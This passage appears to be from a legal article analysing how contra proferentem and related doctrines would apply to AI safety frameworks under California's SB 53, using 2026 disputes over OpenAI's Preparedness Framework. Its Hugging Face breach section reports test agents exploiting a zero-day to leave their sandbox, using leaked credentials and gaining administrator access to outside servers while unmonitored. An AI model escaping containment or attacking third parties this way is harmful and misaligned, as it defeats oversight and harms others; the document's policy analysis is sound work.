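These justifications all concern fairness or incentives, and none depends on the stricter reading being what the parties meant. The US Supreme Court relied on that point in a 2019 case. As ALI's *SCOTUS Cites Contracts 2d in Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) recounts, a hacker tricked an employee of Lamps Plus into disclosing other employees' tax information. One of them, Frank Varela, sued on behalf of about 1,300 colleagues. His employment contract required arbitration but left it unclear whether employees could bring their claims together. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied California's version of contra proferentem, read the contract against Lamps Plus and allowed collective arbitration.

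The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a company has to arbitrate against a whole class only if it has agreed to. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a court uses contra proferentem only after it has failed to discover what the parties intended, so the rule can't show that they agreed to anything. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority also objected that the rule could undermine individual arbitration. Justice Elena Kagan dissented and defended the rule as even-handed and applicable to every kind of contract.

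The decision concerned arbitration and left states free to use contra proferentem in ordinary contract cases, but a developer could still use its reasoning. If the law penalizes a developer for breaking commitments it chose to make, the developer can argue that contra proferentem is a weak basis for finding a commitment, because the rule does not depend on what the developer meant. The Attorney General could answer that SB 53 requires compliance with the published framework, and that the public can see only the published words.

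### Negotiated texts and sophisticated parties

Courts usually do not apply the rule when both sides worked on the wording. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a North Carolina appeal from 1987, an award of $93,695.75 rested on the rule. Marguerite Joyner leased land to a developer, J. R. Adams, who would owe extra rent if the land was not ready by September 30, 1980. By that date Adams had put up buildings on every lot but one, which had roads, water and sewer lines but no building. Joyner thought the lease required buildings, while Adams thought it required only lots ready for them. The trial judge found that they had never agreed on a meaning, read the clause against Adams as its drafter and ruled for Joyner.

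The appeals court held that this was a mistake. Both sides knew the real estate business, had similar bargaining power and had examined this clause during long negotiations. Nothing in the record showed that Adams had chosen the words. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether either side had known, or had reason to know, what the other meant. Joyner's claim would fail unless Adams had reason to know Joyner's meaning and Joyner had no reason to know Adams's.

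Judges often mention that the parties were "sophisticated", meaning experienced and well advised, and some treat this as enough to exclude the rule. Leib and Thel conclude that the real test is usually whether the parties negotiated. In 2000, a court applied contra proferentem against Morgan Stanley's insurer because the investment bank had not negotiated the terms of its policy. By the same reasoning, a court could still apply the rule against a developer that wrote its framework alone, even if the state had expert lawyers.

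That could change if officials became involved in the drafting. Suppose a regulator reviewing a draft asks the company to change "appropriate" to "sufficient", and the company agrees. In a later dispute over "sufficient", the company could argue that the regulator chose the word. A court could respond by asking who wrote each sentence, but it is uncertain whether the rule can be applied that way. The notes to New Jersey's model jury instructions report no case approving the use of the rule on individual paragraphs of a jointly drafted contract. A regulator that wants to keep contra proferentem available might do better to publish general guidance than to edit a company's text.

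### Vague terms, discretion clauses and gaps

Contra proferentem is harder to apply to a vague term than to an ambiguous one like "deploying", though lawyers can sometimes turn a vague term into a question with two answers. In *Kunin v. Benefit Trust Life* (1990), an insurance case, the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether "mental illness" included autism. It read the term against the insurer and held that it did not. Boardman observes that courts and consumers would still have to guess whether the term includes alcoholism or attention deficit disorder.

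The same method would produce odd results for "sufficient safeguards". Suppose a developer's filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and the state asks the court to read "sufficient" against the developer. If 95 fails because a reasonable person could ask for more, then 99 probably fails too, and so might 99.9. A court could look for an upper limit in what comparable developers do. If they had published figures between 90 and 97, it might decide that no reasonable reader would demand more than 97. The standard would then come from those other developers, and the court would have used contra proferentem only to choose the top of their range.

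A court can also find uncertainty in general words that are not really unclear, which is Boardman's complaint about *Adrian Associates*. The exclusion did not specify the source of the water, but it did not specify the color or temperature either, and nobody would say this left it unclear whether hot green water was excluded. Almost any sentence looks incomplete next to a more specific one that somebody thinks of later. If a framework promises to test "every new model", the promise should not become ambiguous because it omits "including small ones".

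Contra proferentem mostly does not apply to discretion clauses such as "where we determine that the risk warrants them", because they are clear about who decides. Contract law's usual check on such power is the duty of good faith, but in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), California's Supreme Court accepted that a contract may expressly permit conduct that the implied duty would otherwise forbid. Contra proferentem could still apply to an ambiguous word within such a clause. "Determine" might mean that an executive formed an opinion, or that someone made a recorded decision after reviewing the tests. A court could insist on the recorded decision, but the company would then owe the state only that record and not a safeguard.

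Section 204 of the Restatement has a separate rule for gaps. When a contract omits an essential term, the court supplies a reasonable one. The commentary observes that courts have sometimes disguised this as interpreting the existing words. If a framework doesn't say what happens when a later test reveals a danger in a model already on the market, a judge who follows section 204 would have to acknowledge adding a term, and would choose a reasonable one rather than the one the developer would most like to avoid.

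### Is contra proferentem a penalty default?

Ayres and Gertner suggested in a footnote to their 1989 article that contra proferentem could be a penalty default rule. They wrote that nobody supposes the parties wanted the anti-drafter term, but the threat of it encourages precise drafting. Eric Posner objected that courts work out what a contract means before they fill its gaps. On this view, contra proferentem is part of interpretation, so it can't be a default rule of any kind.

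Boardman argued in a 2013 study that a term with two rival meanings leaves a gap in a contract just as a missing term does, because the court has no single instruction to follow. In 1970, for example, hijackers seized a Pan American flight for political reasons. Its insurers had excluded losses from "civil commotion", and both sides had sound arguments about whether the hijacking counted. Once a court declares such a term ambiguous, it fills the gap with a default, which in insurance is to cover the loss. The insurer can't opt out of contra proferentem itself, since Boardman expects courts to ignore a clause telling them to read ambiguities in the insurer's favor. But it can avoid each unwelcome result by writing a clearer exclusion. Boardman therefore describes the rule as a mandatory doctrine that produces default terms.

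On this account, the default is also a penalty because courts impose the result the insurer is opposing in the lawsuit, rather than asking what the two sides would have agreed to. Judges have noticed the resemblance to a penalty default but have not settled the question. In a 1991 insurance case, Judge Frank Easterbrook wondered whether the principle was really meant to make the insurer provide information, but he found no sign that Wisconsin's courts understood it that way.

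Boardman acknowledges that the argument may be weaker outside insurance, where reading against the drafter doesn't always lead to the same result. Safety frameworks are similar to insurance in this respect, because the strictest reading for the developer usually requires more testing or more protection. But if a company promises outside evaluators "full access" to a model, for example, the strictest reading might require it to hand over the weights, which would make them easier to steal.

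Boardman's doubts about the rule as policy come from consumer insurance. Few policyholders read their policies closely, so clearer wording may never inform them, and insurers don't always clarify the wording. If insurers extend the cover instead, customers pay for protection that most of them may not have wanted. These objections apply less to safety frameworks, because journalists, researchers and state lawyers read them, and stricter safeguards also protect people who never bought the product. Boardman suggests improving the rule by aiming it at judges, who are certain to read the redrafted clause, and by having courts recommend wording they would accept.

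Boardman (2019) points out in *The Unpredictability of Insurance Interpretation* that insurers often share standard clauses, and that judges know the same words appear in millions of policies. A whole industry can therefore learn from one ruling which phrase to fix. AI developers, by contrast, write their own frameworks in their own terms. They could learn from a ruling on another company's use of "deploying" that courts may read their frameworks strictly, but they would still have to work out which of their own phrases were at risk.

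## Two disputes over the wording of OpenAI's framework

In February and July 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Both disputes depended partly on a few phrases in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so they show how much contra proferentem would change when applied to real wording.

A judge could interpret such a phrase in three ways. Under ordinary interpretation, the judge looks for the best reading. Under deference, the judge accepts the developer's reading if it is reasonable, on the theory that the developer knows what it meant and understands the technology. Under a strict reading, the judge chooses the reasonable meaning that requires the most of the developer.

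### The clause on misalignment safeguards

The framework sets two thresholds for each category of risk, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For each threshold, a table lists the harm that could follow in one column and the safeguards in another.

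One item in the safeguards column for High cyber capability requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix for the standard. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The item doesn't mention how independently the model can work. In the neighboring risk column, however, the description of models that could get around OpenAI's internal controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

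On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized the clause's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High cyber model needed the safeguards for internal deployment. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI added that it had no evidence yet of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

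The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, read the safeguards column literally. It argued that because the model was High, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards, which it did not appear to have put in place before release. OpenAI called this interpretation wrong and said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to the Midas Project's own account, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the language clear (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

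The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The accusation of lawbreaking also depends on whether the Preparedness Framework is the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. In February, Nolan reported that it was, but in July called the framework a voluntary commitment.

### What the rest of the document shows

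OpenAI's best argument is based on the table's layout. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk listed there that involves a model escaping its controls is the one tied to long-range autonomy. If a model can't sustain a long attack without direction, that risk doesn't arise, so the safeguard isn't needed.

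Most of the other evidence in the document favors the critics. The safeguard already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so whoever drafted it knew how to limit it and did not mention autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, where the listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report "If a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Under that wording, High capability is enough to require the report. OpenAI could answer that the entry covers only models that already have long-range autonomy, and that the report is listed only as a "Potential response".

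The appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists claims the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is tests showing that the model can't act autonomously over long periods. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement would never have applied to such a model, so this entry would have almost no use. The appendix is expressly illustrative, which weakens the point a little.

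Ordinary interpretation therefore favors the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly, and a strict reading gives the same result. By calling the wording ambiguous in its note, OpenAI came close to conceding that the critics' reading was reasonable. A court that treated frameworks the way the Texas court treated insurance policies would need little more to adopt that reading. If Calvin is right that the text is clear, OpenAI loses even without contra proferentem.

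OpenAI's defense depends on deference to its own interpretation, and the case for deference is weak. No clause gives the company authority to settle what the framework's words mean. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. These are powers to judge models and risks, and they would have to be read very broadly to include a power to reinterpret a promise. The timing also weakens the case, because OpenAI published its explanation on the day of the release it was defending, and outsiders had no earlier way to learn what the company had meant. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

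OpenAI has kept to its interpretation since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, again treated long-range autonomy as the unmet condition. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment given "Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This explanation fits OpenAI's reading but is poor evidence for it, because Astra had reached Critical by then, and at that level the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not a model is autonomous. OpenAI's consistency after the dispute began also can't show how a reader would have understood the clause in 2025.

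### Who has to prove a lack of autonomy

The two readings are closer in practice than the argument suggests, because both depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had autonomy. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have satisfied the clause by establishing that the model lacked autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading, the company owed nothing unless the model had it. The readings differ in whether uncertainty about the model's autonomy counts against OpenAI, as it does on the critics' reading.

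There was considerable doubt about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. In its March card, OpenAI added that it had observed "limited coherence and goal sustenance" while monitoring the model's internal use. The model had also solved none of the multistage attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular.

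Other results in the GPT-5.3-Codex card suggest that the model did have long-range autonomy. In OpenAI's simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out an entire attack, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI took the results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI also could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end, a capability close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy.

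OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in its two decisions. It classed the model as High because it couldn't rule High out, but on autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough to leave the safeguards off. The framework doesn't specify how sure the company has to be about autonomy, a gap that no reading of the words "long-range autonomy" fills.

The critics' reading avoids the gap because, if OpenAI must establish a lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, doubt counts against the company. OpenAI would have had trouble relying on its other precautions instead. It conceded that its monitoring of internal use did not work in real time and would not have been adequate for such a report.

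### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model for internal use only, and it did most of what followed. OpenAI ran both in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, as agents that could use software tools to carry out tasks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

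According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on July 8 the agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test. They gathered login credentials that users had left exposed online and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

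The breach revived the February dispute. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had excused itself then by denying that its model had long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and Nolan described the research model as more capable. If High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy were both present, the clause applied even on OpenAI's reading, as long as the tests amounted to "large-scale internal deployment".

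The three approaches could lead to different readings of that phrase. Deference would favor OpenAI, which could reply that only a small number of its staff used the research model and that evaluation comes before deployment. A strict reading would measure scale by what the agents did. Hugging Face had traced tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ordinary interpretation could go either way. The clause exists to catch models that escape control, which favors counting activity, but much of the framework treats evaluation and deployment as separate stages.

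If the clause did apply, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had complied. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Had the models reached Critical?

A more serious accusation concerned the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. In cybersecurity, a model can meet the threshold by passing either of two tests. It passes the zero-day test if it can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The model passes the novel-strategy test if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets"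 from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Tyler Johnston thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute in the phrase "of all severity levels". It might require a model to demonstrate the most severe kind of exploit, such as one that takes over the kernel, the core of an operating system. Calvin told Nolan that the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

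"All severity levels" most naturally means the whole range, including the top. A strict reader might argue that any zero-day counts, whatever its severity, but that reading is doubtful. A drafter who meant that would have written "any severity level", and OpenAI's description of the associated risk refers to exploits "for all software". Contra proferentem may therefore not support the strict reading, because it is a rule for choosing among reasonable readings.

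The facts don't support the strict reading much either. On July 19, agents used a kernel exploit against OpenAI's own machines, but OpenAI reports that the underlying flaw was already public. The zero-days it describes were in a single product, Artifactory. The word "many" is therefore a bigger obstacle than the phrase about severity, because even a strict reading can't easily count one product and one company's servers as many critical systems. However, the threshold concerns what a model can do, and further testing might have revealed more capability than the breach did.

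The novel-strategy test makes the argument about severity unnecessary because it mentions neither severity nor the number of systems. But it also contains ambiguous terms, and OpenAI could contest the meaning of each one.

| Wording | What OpenAI could argue | What the breach suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "novel strategies" | Attackers have long used leaked credentials and public websites | The framework's examples of novelty include new zero-days and new ways to control hacked machines; the agents used zero-days and sent commands through a public dataset |
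| "hardened targets" | Users had left Hugging Face credentials exposed | The agents also broke out of OpenAI's own test environment |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | The evaluation set specific tasks, and agents in separate runs shared what they found | Nobody gave the agents Hugging Face as a target or a plan for attacking it |

It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the agents had not beaten a hardened target, because its technical report describes the test environment as secure. The company would have to play down the protection around some of its most dangerous experiments.

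The critics have a good case under ordinary interpretation that the research model was Critical, and a better one under a strict reading, which resolves each doubtful word against OpenAI. The main obstacle is a discretion clause, under which a finding that a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group reviews that evidence. OpenAI could argue that its duties begin only when it makes such a finding. But the framework also requires safeguards for systems that "reach" Critical capability, which suggests that the capability itself triggers the duty. Under a strict reading it would, though a deferential judge would probably accept OpenAI's argument.

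Deferring to OpenAI's judgment still requires that OpenAI made one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory in late June, and their activity knocked it offline on July 4. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. If nobody asked during those weeks whether the research model had become Critical, OpenAI can't claim deference on that question.

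OpenAI's later statements partly show how it applies the threshold. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra, which had no part in the breach, as the first model it was designating Critical, so the research model had not received that label. OpenAI's evidence for Astra included an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and another that took full control of a hardened operating system. The severity of these exploits fits the natural meaning of "all severity levels". But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and a challenger could cite that generous use of the word when arguing about the research model.

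A court would still need the logs, and people able to interpret them, to determine what the research model could do. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior, and expected them to publish their own report. Their findings could affect the outcome more than any rule about ambiguous wording.

### "Halt further development"

When a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, which satisfies "halt" on any reading from that date. But if the model was Critical before the breach, the duty began earlier, and OpenAI kept using the model while the duty applied.

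Astra is a harder case. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run while smaller ones went ahead. It restarted a large run on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

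No reasonable reading of "halt" includes slowing down, so a judge wouldn't need contra proferentem to interpret that word. It is harder to decide whether the duty to halt had begun. In early August, OpenAI suspected but had not confirmed that Astra was Critical. In February, it had applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex on the same degree of suspicion, and a judge reading strictly would hold OpenAI to that practice. But the framework requires only additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. This suggests that a full halt requires more than suspicion, so ordinary interpretation probably favors OpenAI, as deference would.

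Even if the duty to halt began on August 7, it might not have lasted long. The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the necessary standards, which it can do by writing them down. A separate provision requires adequate safeguards during development, but the halt can end before anyone installs them. OpenAI announced stricter controls and its suspicion about Astra on the same day. If those controls counted as the required standards, the halt could have ended on the day it began.

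A strict reading would require a complete set of standards covering both safeguards and security, but it couldn't settle how demanding they had to be. The framework refers to "a Critical standard" but doesn't contain one, so OpenAI had promised to stop until it met a standard it hadn't yet written. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

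## Legal routes to a strict reading when there is no contract

A strict reading would help OpenAI's critics, but contra proferentem protects the party to a contract that didn't write it, and a safety framework has no such party. Nobody signed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, paid for it or promised anything in return. California's version of the rule is one of the Civil Code's provisions on interpreting contracts, so a judge has no direct authority to apply it to a safety framework.

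The Attorney General could make the technical argument that a developer's framework is a contract. The Restatement defines a contract as a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy, and SB 53 gives a remedy when a developer breaks a promise in its framework. But the Restatement also describes a promise as made to someone, the promisee. A court would more likely see the commitment as a regulatory duty whose content the developer writes.

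A company's public statement can become a contract if someone does what the company asks in it. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), an English company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both and won the money. An AI developer doesn't ask readers of its safety framework to do anything, so nobody can accept the framework in this way. Online privacy policies are a closer comparison. Customers sued Northwest Airlines over its privacy policy after the airline gave passenger records to NASA. In 2004, federal judges in Minnesota and North Dakota ruled that the privacy policy was a general statement of company policy and not a contract.

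Anyone who wants a strict reading therefore needs another law that holds developers to their published words. Several laws do this, but unclear wording hurts the developer under some and protects it under others.

### A suit under SB 53

Under SB 53, a developer's framework can be enforced without a contract, because the duty to comply comes from the statute. If the Attorney General sues over a broken promise, the court has to decide what the framework required. The act requires judges to construe its own text liberally, in line with its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting the developer's framework.

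Without a contract, a judge would apply California's general rules for interpreting written documents. Judges normally decide what a document means, unless the answer depends on disputed outside evidence, such as conflicting testimony about how an industry uses a term. Under section 1858 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge interpreting "a statute or instrument" may not "insert what has been omitted". If a framework counts as an instrument, this rule hurts the state wherever the framework has a gap. For example, a judge couldn't add a missing duty to withdraw a released model that later proves dangerous, even if the omission were obvious.

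Section 1864 of the same code is more promising for the state. When two constructions of a provision are "otherwise equally proper", the judge should take the one "most favorable to the party in whose favor the provision was made". The rule depends on whom the provision protects, not on who drafted it, and a promise to put safeguards on a dangerous model plainly protects the public. The developer would object that the section opens by referring to an "agreement" and that the public is not a "party" to anything. Even if the state won that argument, the rule would only break ties. It could settle whether "deploying" includes in-house use, but not how much protection is "sufficient".

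The purpose of SB 53 may matter more than either section. The duty to comply would accomplish little if a developer could choose the meaning of its own words later. A judge could use that reasoning to refuse to defer to the developer without mentioning contra proferentem. The developer would reply that courts usually read penalty provisions narrowly and that it had no fair notice of the stricter meaning.

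### The good-faith exception

SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so unclear wording helps the company that wrote it when the state relies on this ban. A statement must be both reasonable and made in good faith, so the exemption does not cover a sincere but careless statement or a defensible one that the company privately disbelieved.

In February, OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. If a court later decided that the framework had required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, that statement would have been wrong, but OpenAI could well escape liability for it under the exception. OpenAI had published its narrower reading on the day of the release, which is some evidence of good faith, and the layout of the framework's table gave it an argument that the reading was reasonable.

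The developer could not use the good-faith exception to excuse the missing safeguards, because the legislature attached it only to statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework still breaks the duty to comply with it. Good faith might reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. When the wording is ambiguous, the state therefore has reason to base its case on what the developer did, and to save the ban on misleading statements for cases where internal messages show that staff knew the statements were misleading.

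### Deception law and the second meaning

The rule closest to contra proferentem outside contract law comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If a statement conveys more than one meaning to reasonable consumers, "one of which is false, the seller is liable for the misleading interpretation".

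Under this test, a seller's statement is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most consumers read it differently and another reading was better. Suppose a developer advertises the earlier promise about "deploying" a new model, and a fair number of business customers take the word to include in-house use. If engineers used a model in-house before anyone assessed it, the claim is deceptive. This result matches the strict version of contra proferentem that the Texas court applied to insurance.

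The Commission can find an implied claim in words that are literally true. Kraft advertised that each cheese slice was made from five ounces of milk, which was true, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium. The Commission decided that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld that finding and accepted that the Commission could rely on its own reasoned analysis of the advertisements without a consumer survey.

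Under this test, the Commission ignores outlandish misunderstandings, and a statement aimed at specialists is deceptive only if it would mislead reasonable specialists. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on two columns of a table and an appendix. Most ChatGPT users have never seen that table, so they have no false beliefs about it. Deception law therefore fits the broad assurances in a launch announcement better than the clauses of a framework, unless the state can show that corporate buyers or other expert readers relied on those clauses. Materiality is a smaller obstacle, because the Commission presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to consumers.

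A vague promise can still expose a company to a deception claim if its conduct falls far enough below any plausible standard. The drug company Eli Lilly told users of its websites that it had security measures to protect their confidential information. In 2001, an employee emailed the subscribers to its Prozac reminder service and revealed all 669 of their addresses to one another. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Lilly's assurances were deceptive because it had not taken appropriate measures, such as training the employee and checking the email program before using it. Lilly settled in 2002, so no court tested the theory. By the same logic, a promise of "sufficient safeguards" would be deceptive if a developer had hardly any, but it would be much harder to challenge if the developer's filter stopped 95 dangerous requests in 100.

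Deception law also works a little better than contract law against a discretion clause. "We will add safeguards where we determine that the risk warrants them" implies that someone makes the determination, so the sentence misleads readers if nobody does. A gap in a commitment is harder to challenge, because the Commission distinguishes half-truths, which mislead by what they leave out, from complete silence. In 1984, it ruled that International Harvester's failure to warn farmers that its tractors could spray hot fuel was unfair but not deceptive.

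A promise about the future isn't false merely because the developer later breaks it, so the Commission would have to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, had no reasonable basis for it, or kept displaying it after ceasing to follow it. The usual remedy is an order to stop the deception, and a first violation normally brings no fine. The developer could obey the order by deleting the promise, which SB 53 wouldn't prevent if its framework still covered the ten topics in some form.

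### California's version of the test

The UCL forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent without intent to defraud. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a California appeals court asked whether a significant portion of the public or of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could probably be misled. The test closely resembles the FTC's, and a public prosecutor doesn't have to show that any particular person relied on the statement. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge decides the case without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties.

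The UCL can reach statements that don't look like advertising. In the 1990s, Nike answered criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the UCL, alleging that these contained false claims. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that its speech had full First Amendment protection. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court sided with Kasky, four to three. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers, or to people such as reporters who would influence them. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case without deciding it, and the parties settled. A safety framework contains similar factual claims about a developer's own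 operations, and its readers include corporate customers and reporters.

Under California law, ambiguity doesn't always hurt the author. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), a shopper complained that the name "Nature Fusion" and a picture of an avocado on a shampoo bottle suggested a natural product. The Ninth Circuit found the front label ambiguous and held that a reasonable shopper who was unsure would check the ingredients on the back. If a court treated a framework the same way, a developer accused of misleading readers with one sentence could point to a qualification in an appendix. The developer would then be safer with a vague headline followed by small print than with a clear headline that the small print contradicts. This reasoning would not have helped OpenAI much in February, because its appendix mostly supported the critics.

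### Investors and puffery

Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead because they omit something, in connection with the sale of securities. Both investors and the SEC can sue under it. Judges often end these cases early by finding that the statement was "puffery", meaning praise or reassurance too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on.

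The doctrine rewards vague drafting more clearly than any other discussed here. Hewlett-Packard published a code of ethics that its chief executive then broke. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by investors because the code stated aspirations and made no claim that a court could test as true or false. The court added that merely publishing a code was unlikely to influence a reasonable investor, since SEC rules called for companies to publish one. A developer could make the same argument about a framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 also requires the developer to follow what it publishes, which gives investors more reason to believe it.

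Specific claims about safety are less likely to count as puffery. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record, which included published injury rates. Massey argued that its statements about safety were puffery, but a federal court in West Virginia let the case go ahead in 2012. If an AI developer publishes "two independent laboratories tested this model for four weeks", investors can check the claim, as they could with Massey's injury rates, but they can't check "we take testing extremely seriously".

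Discretion clauses get closer scrutiny because they often lead a company to announce an opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are sufficient". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. The equivalent for a developer would be calling its safeguards sufficient without testing them.

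This route is becoming more relevant as developers prepare to sell shares. Anthropic filed a second amendment to its registration statement on November 10, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. A company that sells shares under a registration statement is liable to buyers for material misstatements in it, even if the buyers can't prove intent. But buyers must prove that a statement about safety was definite enough to be false, so a company preparing to go public has a reason to copy the vaguest parts of its framework into the filing and leave out the rest.

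### The EU AI Office

In Europe, a regulator reads the framework before any court does. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers under the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must write a framework, follow it and give the office access to an unredacted copy.

Under a clause in the safety chapter, readers should interpret it in good faith and in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The drafters explained that AI changes too fast for a purely literal reading. Another passage recognizes the precautionary principle where there is too little scientific data to assess a risk fully.

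Neither passage mentions who wrote the words. A purpose-based reading will often match the strict one, since more testing usually reduces risk, but the two can differ. For example, a purpose-based reading would count against treating a promise of "full access" for evaluators as a duty to hand over the weights. The clause also governs the chapter, not each company's framework. But signatories write their frameworks to carry out the chapter, so the AI Office has good grounds for reading both the same way.

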